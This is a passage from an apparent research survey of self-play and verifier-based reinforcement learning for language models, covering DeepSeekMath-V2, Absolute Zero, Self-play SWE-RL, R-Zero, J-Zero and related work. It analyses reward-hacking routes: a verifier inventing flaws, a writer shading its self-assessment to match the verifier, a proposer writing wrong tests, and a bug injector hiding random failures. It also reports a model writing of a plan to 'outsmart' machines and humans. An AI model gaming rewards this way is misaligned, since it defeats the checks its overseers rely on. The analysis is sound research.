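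The new reward also changes the verifier's best strategy when it can't find a likely flaw. Suppose it gives a proof a 90% chance of being fatally flawed but can't find the flaw. Under the first reward, it could invent one, score the proof 0 and earn 0.9 on average. Under the new reward, an invented flaw earns nothing, while accepting the proof earns 0.1 on average. The verifier therefore does better by accepting any proof in which it can't find a real flaw. This makes its criticisms more trustworthy, but also makes it more likely to accept proofs with well-hidden errors.

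On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained equally accurate. These ratings were also part of the verifier's reward, so the increase shows that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates higher. Experts would have to score analyses from before and after this training to determine whether the verifier's criticisms improved by that much.

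### Rewarding the writer for judging its own proof

The simplest reward for the proof writer is the verifier's score. But when Shao and colleagues asked the writer to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

writer's reward = format × (0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)

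self-assessment reward = (1 − |writer's score − verifier's score|) × meta-verifier's score

Here the meta-verifier's score applies to the writer's assessment of its own proof.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's self-assessment | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faults, score 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Names the fatal error, score 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | No faults, score 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Names the minor error, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
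| 1 | Invents a fatal error, score 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | No faults, score 1 | 1 |

A correct proof with a worthless self-assessment still earns a higher reward than a slightly flawed proof with a perfect self-assessment, so the writer can't make up for a weak proof by assessing it accurately. The best strategy is to find and fix the faults in a draft before answering.

All of this assumes the verifier is right. If it misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, a writer that reports no faults earns 1, while one that points out the error and scores its own proof 0 earns 0.76. The self-assessment reward measures agreement with the verifier, much like the toy verifier's reward for agreeing with the solver.

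The reward may also encourage the writer to give up on very hard problems. An empty proof that the writer correctly labels as empty would earn 0.24, while a serious attempt with a fatal error that the writer overlooks earns nothing. V1-PairRL had trouble with empty programs for a different reason, but Shao and colleagues do not report a similar collapse.

### Labelling new proofs

In each round, the team trains the verifier first, then trains the writer starting from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the new verifier starts from a model that can both verify and write proofs.

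As the writer improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs labelled examples of them. Experts first labelled these proofs with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports faults, the model writes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
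3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error. At least one of eight independent analyses would find it 83% of the time, and 64 would almost never miss it. But if the verifier consistently overlooks a certain kind of gap, more analyses won't help. A proof with that gap then enters the training data with a perfect score, and the next verifier learns to accept the gap. The meta-verifier can't prevent this because it only examines faults that an analysis has reported.

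For training, experts scored the first proofs and the verifier's analyses, and they labelled new proofs in the earlier rounds. In the last two rounds, the automated process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no figures.

### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts, rather than the system's own verifier, gave the final grades to the top-scoring proof for each problem.

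| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores reach the gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 exceeds the best human score of 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the writer usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier was useful on these 24 problems. But Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the meta-verifier or the self-assessment reward, so the contest results don't show how much either one contributed.

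They also reported that the model beat GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league. Their own final verifier graded the proofs, and they had trained the writer to score well with such a verifier, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the contest results.

An outside evaluation in *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat reassuring. With Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 60.6% on ProofBench, two sets of proof problems, while Gemini 3 Pro itself scored 58.7% and 66.7%. A human evaluator mostly agreed with this grader on a sample of proofs from the paper's own 4B model, though the grader was occasionally a little more generous.

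DeepSeek soon reused the techniques in a general-purpose model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Speciale version scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 102 out of 126 on CMO 2025, both gold-medal scores.

### AdvancedMathBench: comparing reasons with an expert's

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (July 2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the DeepSeek paper lacks. They trained a 35B verifier, based on Intern-S2-Preview, on undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs.

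Their meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, has an easier job than DeepSeek's. It sees an expert's notes on each proof and compares the verifier's criticisms with them. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The verifier gets

- 1 for accepting a valid proof, or for rejecting an invalid one and finding all the relevant errors;
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding a few minor false complaints;
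- 0.5 for rejecting an invalid proof for mostly wrong reasons;
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

The verifier that is 90% sure the proof has a flaw but can't find it now earns 0.45 on average by rejecting the proof for a poor reason and 0.1 by accepting it. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, this one still encourages the verifier to reject the proof.

Kong and colleagues used 94 held-out proofs to test each addition to the training. The table gives the percentages of valid and invalid proofs judged correctly, and the harmonic mean of the two, called balanced F1. The second and third rows use alternative rewards, and each later row adds to the one above it.

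| Verifier | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward from the meta-verifier | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More annotated difficult proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accept only if all eight checks pass | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, but only slightly. The 4.8-point gain on invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs, even if nearly all 94 were invalid. Adding valid proofs to the training data helped much more, because the earlier data was mostly flawed proofs, which had made the verifier too quick to reject.

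These figures measure only the verdicts, so they may understate how much the meta-verifier improves the reasons. In a larger test on 888 proofs, Kong and colleagues scored both verdicts and reasons. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% once the meta-verifier also graded its reasons. The average drop across the 11 models tested was 12.3 points. Correct verdicts with poor reasons are therefore common even among strong models not trained on this reward.

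The rule of eight checks raised the rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance of valid ones by only 2 points. All eight checks passed 15% of the invalid proofs and 79.4% of the valid ones. If mistakes varied randomly from one check to the next, almost no invalid proofs and only about a fifth of the valid ones would have passed. A single check accepts about 23% of invalid proofs, so roughly two thirds of the invalid proofs that pass one check pass all eight. DeepSeek's verifier is a different model, but if its mistakes repeat in the same way, its automatic labels will contain many of them.

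### What keeps the meta-verifier correct

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This is plausible, since the meta-verifier can dismiss a complaint that 4k² can be odd by checking one line of the proof. But some reported faults take more mathematical skill to assess, such as a claim that a theorem doesn't apply in a particular case.

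The meta-verifier's only reported source of outside judgement is the expert scores for the verifier's analyses. Those analyses came from an early verifier, while later meta-verifications concern subtler errors in proofs by a stronger writer. After the first training stage, the same model performed both verification and meta-verification, so the mistake that leads it to report a false fault may also lead it to confirm that fault. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Qu and colleagues point out, DeepSeek did not release the training data.

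How well a reward tracks quality can depend on the judge's accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on medical and science tasks. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time. During training, its reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With a judge that agreed 92% of the time, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close. Shao and colleagues don't report a comparable figure for their meta-verifier, so it is hard to say which judge it resembles.

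Overall accuracy may not be enough, because a judge can improve on one kind of error but not another. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a model better at judging proofs but did not improve its precision on problems with final answers.

Yang and colleagues tested their automatic labels more openly. They asked three frontier models for five judgements of each proof and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then audited samples from 30 groups of proofs, which differed in the source of the problems, the prompting method or the model that wrote the proofs. Twelve groups failed the audit despite the unanimous judgements, and the team discarded them. In the other 18, the labels matched human judgements 94.3% of the time on average. The audits took less than 100 hours, compared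 with an estimated 1,200 hours or more to label the whole dataset by hand.

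## Proposer and solver graded by running code: Absolute Zero and its controlled tests

DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer trained on problems from human contests. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) instead trained one language model as both the proposer, which writes problems, and the solver, which attempts them. The problems concern small Python programs, so a code executor can work out the answers. This training uses no human-written problems or answers, although the model had already learned from human code and text during pretraining.

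### Three tasks from one program

Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 4], it returns 6. The solver can face three types of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 6.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Here [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4].
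- **Induction:** The solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The trainer also checks inputs that the solver has not seen, so a program that only lists the known answers fails.

The proposer writes programs and inputs, but the executor calculates the outputs, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. To encourage variety, the trainer shows the proposer several earlier tasks and tells it to write a different one.

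A task then enters training only if its program runs without an error, returns something, avoids certain packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output when the trainer runs it twice.

### The solve-rate reward

The solver attempts each new task several times. If s is the solve rate, the main rewards are

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

solver's reward = 1 for a correct answer

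A wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5. A badly formatted response or a proposal that fails the gate earns −1. The trainer normalises rewards separately for each of the six combinations of role and task type.

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns the proposer 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5. A task that it never solves earns nothing, so aiming for extremely hard tasks is risky. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

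(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%. At 5% it is only 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight times.

The formula measures how hard a task is, which is only a proxy for how much the solver can learn from it. Suppose a program prints a random whole number from 1 to 4. A solver that guesses will match the recorded output a quarter of the time, so the proposer gets a high reward even though the solver has nothing to learn. The gate rejects most such programs by running them twice and comparing the outputs, but it would still admit this one a quarter of the time, when both runs print the same number.

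### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues evaluated their models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, giving the two subjects equal weight in the overall score. Their best 7B model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected problems. But those two models were trained from different starting models, so the next table compares models that started from the same one.

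| Starting model | Before training | Best model trained on human-selected problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero clearly led with the coding model but fell short with the general one. Its most surprising result is in mathematics, where the coding model's average rose from 23.9% to 39.1% although it was trained only on programs. Models that other groups had trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Absolute Zero's overall gains grew with the size of the coding model, from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B.

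To test whether the proposer's reward helped, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the same model propose tasks without reward. With the general 7B model, the average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%, so most of the 7-point gain did not depend on rewarding the proposer. Leaving earlier tasks out of the proposer's prompt for deduction and abduction did more harm, lowering the average to 43.8%. Each figure comes from a single setting without repeated training runs, so the 1.4-point difference may be partly chance.

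Absolute Zero also reports an "uh-oh moment", when a model based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model produced several worrying passages, but the paper does not measure how common they were or whether self-play caused them.

### Switching off the gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (May 2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the data gate or the rewards keep this kind of training stable. They used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles and only one type of task, predicting a program's output. They varied three parts of the design:

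- **The solver's reward.** A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the executor's output. The alternative is a self-consistency reward, equal to the share of the 16 answers to the same task that agree with the solver's answer, including itself.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solve rate over eight new attempts. For a grounded proposer, the executor's output determines which attempts are right. An ungrounded proposer uses the output that it claimed itself.
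- **The gate.** When on, it admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. When off, it admits any proposal that the trainer can parse.

They repeated the experiment in a small language they designed for it, with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ADD(x, y)) means "if x is greater than y, subtract y from x; otherwise, add them". With x = 5 and y = 2, the answer is 3. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer, whereas a Python program's output can vary between runs.

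The table shows the final accuracy. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
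| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned to predict Python outputs with the gate on, even when neither role's reward used the executor's answers. With the gate off, it lost nearly all of its ability to predict outputs under every reward, and it also got worse at finding inputs and writing code. In the small language, only the solvers with self-consistency rewards ended clearly below their starting accuracy.

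### Agreeing on a wrong answer

A self-consistency reward can train the solver to repeat a wrong answer. Suppose a program outputs 15, and in 16 attempts the solver answers 15 six times and 12 ten times. Each wrong answer earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each right one earns 0.375, so GRPO makes 12 more likely. Once all 16 answers are 12, they all earn 1 and the reward no longer changes the solver.

Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's accuracy from its average self-consistency reward. In the example, the gap starts at about 0.16 (a reward of 0.53 minus an accuracy of 0.375). It reaches 1 when the solver always gives the same wrong answer. In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap rose to nearly 1 within about 200 steps. It also grew in the small language, though by less, so Python's quirks can't be the only cause. Systems that use majority votes as answers, such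 as R-Zero, face a similar risk.

The gate never shows the solver a correct answer, but it probably brings the reward closer to correctness by removing ambiguous tasks. According to Pu and colleagues, agreement is easiest to reach on those tasks, where it has little to do with being right. On a clear program, separate attempts are likely to agree if they work through the code correctly.

### Programs without a fixed answer

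The grounded solvers collapsed in Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as random hashing or how Python displays decimals. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs. The trainer records one order as the answer, so a solver that reasons correctly about the program will still often be marked wrong.

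The proposer's reward may have encouraged this. As the paper defines it, the reward has no exception for a solve rate of zero, so a task that the solver never solves gets the full 1 point. Absolute Zero would give the same task 0. The experiment doesn't show whether the grounded solvers would still have collapsed with Absolute Zero's version of the reward. Pu and colleagues also don't fully explain why accuracy fell so far. An uninformative reward should have left the model near its starting accuracy of 0.14, so something in the training must have made it worse.

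In the small language, no expression has an ambiguous answer, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The three gated runs scored between 0.60 and 0.63, while one ungated run with a grounded solver scored 0.58. Each score comes from 150 expressions and has a standard error of about 0.04, so these differences could easily be chance, and it is unclear whether the gate helps grounded solvers. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be chance.

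### Does a grounded proposer make things worse?

Among the ungated Python runs with self-consistency solvers, the one with a grounded proposer collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer writes clearer tasks, which help the solver's answers converge sooner. These answers can be wrong, since the solver's reward ignores correctness. An ungrounded proposer has less incentive to write clear tasks, because it can earn the full reward for any program by labeling it with an output that the solver will not give.

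This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The results in the small language don't clearly support it either, since the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the run with the ungrounded one at 0.18. With one reported run per combination, the difference in speed could also be chance. The results better support a simpler conclusion, that checking the proposer's reward against real outputs does not make up for leaving those outputs out of the solver's reward.

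### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a random share of the programs it would normally reject, with ungrounded rewards for both roles. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

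This collapse was easy to miss in a broader validation score, which included easier and less closely related tasks, because that score fell below its starting value of 0.313 only at a 70% leak. At a 40% leak it was 0.329, compared with 0.619 after training with a strict gate, so nearly all of the improvement from training had already disappeared.

With a 5% leak, bad tasks make up about 5% of the admitted training tasks if half of the proposals fail the gate's checks, but 31% if nine in ten fail. The same leak can therefore become more harmful as the proposer gets worse.

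Another run tested whether a leak is safer later in training. It used a strict gate for the first 150 steps and a 5% leak after that. At step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run with a strict gate throughout. Surprisingly, its accuracy was also much lower than that of the run with a 5% leak from the beginning. Starting the leak later might be more harmful, or results may vary a lot between runs.

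Pu and colleagues conclude that data gating, rather than reward design, determines whether self-play is stable. Their experiments provide good evidence for a narrower claim, that a solver needs tasks with definite answers, whether a gate or the environment ensures this. In the small language, grounded solvers did not collapse without a gate, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous answers. The experiments covered two tasks with one 4B model, short answers and one kind of gate, and they did not include the gated combination of an ungrounded proposer and a grounded solver. They don't show that a gate would keep training stable despite a poor reward in longer tasks, such as repairing software.

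### Self-play SWE-RL: seven checks on a bug

Self-play SWE-RL applies a much stricter gate to real software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026, first released in December 2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained one model both to add bugs to existing projects and to repair them. The bug injector writes one patch that breaks the code and a second that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The solver sees the second patch in reverse, which shows it what the repaired code must do.

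The injector also has to find out how to run the project's tests and write a parser for the results. A bug enters training only if it passes seven checks:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every test file that the injector changed.
2. The parser correctly reports which tests passed and failed.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes at least a minimum number of code files.
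5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. Weakening the tests makes some of these failures disappear.
7. Restoring any one of the changed code files makes at least one failing test pass.

The last check removes irrelevant changes. It also rejects some real bugs, such as one that breaks two files when every failing test passes only if both are restored.

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise. The trainer restores the original test files before grading, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The injector's reward is

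- −1 if the bug fails a check;
- −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the solve rate.

For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so both rewards rank these bugs in the same order and have the same ideal difficulty. The main difference is that an impossible bug now earns only slightly more than an invalid one.

Wei and colleagues started from a 32B version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. The self-play model consistently scored higher than a model trained on the same projects with human bug descriptions and tests.

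As with Absolute Zero, feedback about difficulty contributed little. When the injector earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the final results were almost as good as with a reward based on solve rate. Wei and colleagues suggest that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the injector to learn what makes a bug suitably hard. The injector's instructions mattered more. When simply asked to add a bug, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. Instructions to delete substantial pieces of code, or to undo past changes to the project, produced better training tasks.

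### Valid tasks that teach nothing

The seven checks can't ensure that a bug is worth learning from. Wei and colleagues describe how an injector could exploit its reward by adding code that fails at random and making the project too confusing for the solver to find that code. The injector could then choose the failure rate that maximizes its reward, whatever the solver does. Running the code twice might not reveal this, because the result could depend on the exact text of the repaired code. Each repair would then give the same result every time, while different repairs would succeed or fail as if by chance.

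A simpler strategy is to keep making one kind of task harder. For example, a proposer of arithmetic problems could ask for longer and longer multiplications as the solver improves and never cover anything else. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities and do not report that their model used them. They recommend basing tasks on varied real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. Self-Guided Self-Play addresses a related issue, needless complexity, by scoring the problems themselves.

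Many valid tasks may fail to teach the solver simply because all attempts at them get the same result. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 63 valid generated bugs, with four repair attempts at each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and succeeded on three, so GRPO could learn from only the other 13. Their own version of Self-play SWE-RL raised a 30B model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 29.1%, a much smaller gain than Wei and colleagues reported. This does not contradict the original result, because they used a different model and only 101 source issues, but it suggests that the method may need a larger or more varied collection of projects to work well.

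Generated bugs can also become unlike the bugs people make, since tests check only whether a bug breaks something. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) addresses this with a small reference set of bugs. The generator gets a higher reward for bugs that resemble these, and the solver also trains on the reference bugs. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play. The gain was 11 points on bugs written by language models but only 3.4 on bugs made by people.

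### Propose, Solve, Verify: proofs instead of tests

Even a good set of tests covers only some inputs. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (December 2025), Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues used formal verification, which covers every input that a specification allows. The proposer writes a specification of what a program must do, and the solver writes the program in Rust together with a proof. The verification tool Verus then checks that the program meets the specification.

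Verus rejects any program that violates its specification, but the specification can be too weak. If it requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus may also reject a correct program because it can't complete the proof, and GRPO would then penalise correct work. To avoid this, Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on examples that Verus had accepted, starting again from the original model in each round.

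The proposer gets no reward and its weights do not change. Instead, its prompt contains a target difficulty and 12 earlier problems labelled "easy", "medium", "hard" or "impossible" according to the solver's recent success. This gives limited control over difficulty, as the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at problems meant to be hard, with wide variation within both groups. Removing the labels lowered the average score across three benchmarks from 43.3% to 40.9%. Using the same examples in every prompt, which made the new problems less varied, lowered it to 38.7%.

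The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and repeated each training run five times. Starting from one collection of specifications, the system solved 25.3% of problems at the first attempt on a separate benchmark, MBPP-Verified. A solver trained in the same way but without new problems solved 11.0%. The paper's headline 9.6-fold improvement comes from a test in which both systems trained on specifications from the benchmark itself, and the comparison solver scored only 3.8%.

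Wilf and colleagues also removed the two uses of Verus separately. When the solver trained on all of its programs, including those Verus had rejected, its first-attempt accuracy fell by more than half on all three benchmarks. Removing the data gate, which checks for invalid specifications, wasted over half of the solver's attempts but did not affect what it learned. Pu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Python, where the gate mattered more than the solver's reward. Verus rejects every program written for an invalid specification, so a bad task never produces a training example, whereas an ambiguous Python program still produces an output that training can treat as correct.

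## Proposer and solver without an answer key: R-Zero and J-Zero

Absolute Zero can run a program to get the right answer, but no program can reliably answer a word problem that a language model has just invented. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the solver answer each question several times and uses its most common answer as the label.

R-Zero, first released in August 2025, starts with two copies of the same base model. The proposer, which R-Zero calls the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the solver tries to answer them. The training uses no human-written questions or answers.

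### The two rewards

In each round, the challenger trains first, against a frozen solver that answers every question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, then

uncertainty reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

A vote share of 0.5 gives a reward of 1, a share of 0.75 gives 0.5, and a share of 1 gives 0. If all ten answers are different, the share is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

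The challenger could exploit this reward by writing the same good question again and again. The trainer therefore groups questions with similar wording and subtracts a repetition penalty:

challenger's reward = max(0, uncertainty reward − group size / batch size)

If 30 questions in a batch of 100 are near-copies of each other, each one's reward drops by 0.3. A question in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.

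The trained challenger then writes 8,000 new questions. Huang and colleagues keep the questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on these and receives a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The paper describes this reward as verifiable because a program can check the match, but the label comes from the solver's earlier answers.

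### What an even split can mean

The uncertainty reward can't tell why the solver's answers disagree. The next table shows three invented cases.

| Question | The solver's ten answers | Majority label | Uncertainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but clear | The right answer five times, five different wrong ones | Right | 1 |
| Hard, with a common trap | The same wrong answer five times, the right one three times, two others | Wrong | 1 |
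| "How many even numbers are there between 2 and 10?" | "5" five times, "3" five times | Depends on how the tie is broken | 1 |

The third question is ambiguous because the answer depends on whether 2 and 10 count. All three questions pass the filter, but only the first clearly helps the solver. Training on the second penalises right answers, and training on the third makes the solver prefer one reading for no good reason.

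Huang and colleagues argue that their filter also removes ambiguous questions, since these often produce little agreement. The filter does remove them when the answers scatter widely, but not when a question has two natural readings. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, also required the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. This requirement would reject the ambiguous question but still accept the trap, where the vote is five to three. It raised an 8B model's average mathematics score by 1.4 points in their system, which builds on R-Zero.

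Even a clear question with a correct label may not teach the intended skill. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises the uncertainty reward when training models to use tools on images, because a solver can be uncertain about a question that doesn't require a tool.

### Worse labels, better scores

According to VentureBeat, the R-Zero researchers found that the accuracy of the majority labels, measured against a stronger language model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with R-Zero's reward and a filter on vote share alone. Measured against answers that people had checked, label accuracy fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. The challenger was learning to write harder questions, so the decline does not mean that the solver was getting worse.

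The solver's benchmark scores rose at first. The table gives R-Zero's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The 8B results come from the *R-Zero* project page, which covers three rounds.

| Qwen3 base model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
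| 8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | Not given |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Without the repetition penalty, the 4B model reached only 45.8%, so variety accounted for about half of its gain.

Training can help even when more than a third of the labels are wrong, because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose that 63% of the majority-vote labels are right, and that half of the solver's answers to each question match the label. The solver's accuracy is then at most 50%, because half of its answers are right when the label is right, and at most half are right when the label is wrong. If it learned to give the majority answer every time, its accuracy would rise to 63%.

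Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, analysed an idealised form of training on majority votes. Under their guarantee, the accuracy of single answers moves towards that of the model's initial majority vote. This suggests a limit, because the guarantee doesn't extend to finding answers the model could not already produce.

The limit also does not explain why scores eventually fell. Bad labels are a plausible cause, since self-consistency rewards also drove the solver towards shared wrong answers in Pu and colleagues' controlled runs. Wei and colleagues improved label accuracy on the fifth-round questions from 65% to 75% by recording the solver's recurring errors, directing new questions at them and applying the stricter vote filter. Their system peaked in round 5 and then declined, while a version that did not target errors peaked in round 3. Targeting errors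 also changed which questions the solver practised, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better labels.

### Self-Questioning Language Models

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method in the same month as R-Zero. The proposer and solver share weights, and training starts from only a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The proposer does not supply answers to mathematics questions, because there is no reason to trust its answers more than those of a solver with the same weights.

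As in R-Zero, the solver earns 1 for matching the majority answer. The proposer earns 1 unless the answers all agree or all differ. A question on which nine of ten answers agree therefore earns the full reward, whereas R-Zero would give it 0.2. The simpler reward discourages questions at either extreme but does not push the proposer towards an even split.

For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. This can reward the proposer for writing a wrong test. A correct program passes all five tests if they are right, which earns the proposer nothing, but if one is wrong, the program passes only four and the proposer earns 1.

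Chen and colleagues used 3B Qwen2.5 models and repeated each training run three times. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on Codeforces programming problems. Multiplication suits majority voting because every question has one answer. On linear equations, a baseline that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 55.3%, so more than two thirds of the improvement on that task may have come from better formatting.

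### J-Zero: adding a judge

Majority voting works only when answers can match. Ten good essays on the same subject will all be different, so a vote can't pick out the best one. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, added a judge that gives each response a score, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. The three roles learn from different signals:

- The solver's reward is the judge's score for its response.
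- The challenger's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score on the task, minus a repetition penalty like R-Zero's. The result cannot fall below 0 unless the task is malformed, in which case it is −1 minus the penalty.
- The judge has no reward. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is supposed to be better.

Unlike R-Zero's challenger, J-Zero's challenger earns the most for tasks on which the solver always does badly. It might therefore earn a high reward for asking the solver to summarise an attached report when no report is attached. The trainer limits the damage by training the solver on the tasks with the widest spread of scores. A task on which every response fails would have little spread, so it is unlikely to be chosen.

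The judge's training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(preferred response's score − other response's score)

where the scores are the judge's raw ones and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. If the judge puts the preferred response ahead by one point, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response one point behind, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so the update corrects the judge more strongly.

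Chu and colleagues decide which response in a pair is preferred by how each was produced, not by the judge's own scores. They use two kinds of pairs. In a role pair, the solver and the challenger both answer a task, and the solver's response counts as better because only the solver has been trained to answer. In a subtask pair, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined response counts as better than the solver's direct one.

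### Do J-Zero's gains hold up outside the loop?

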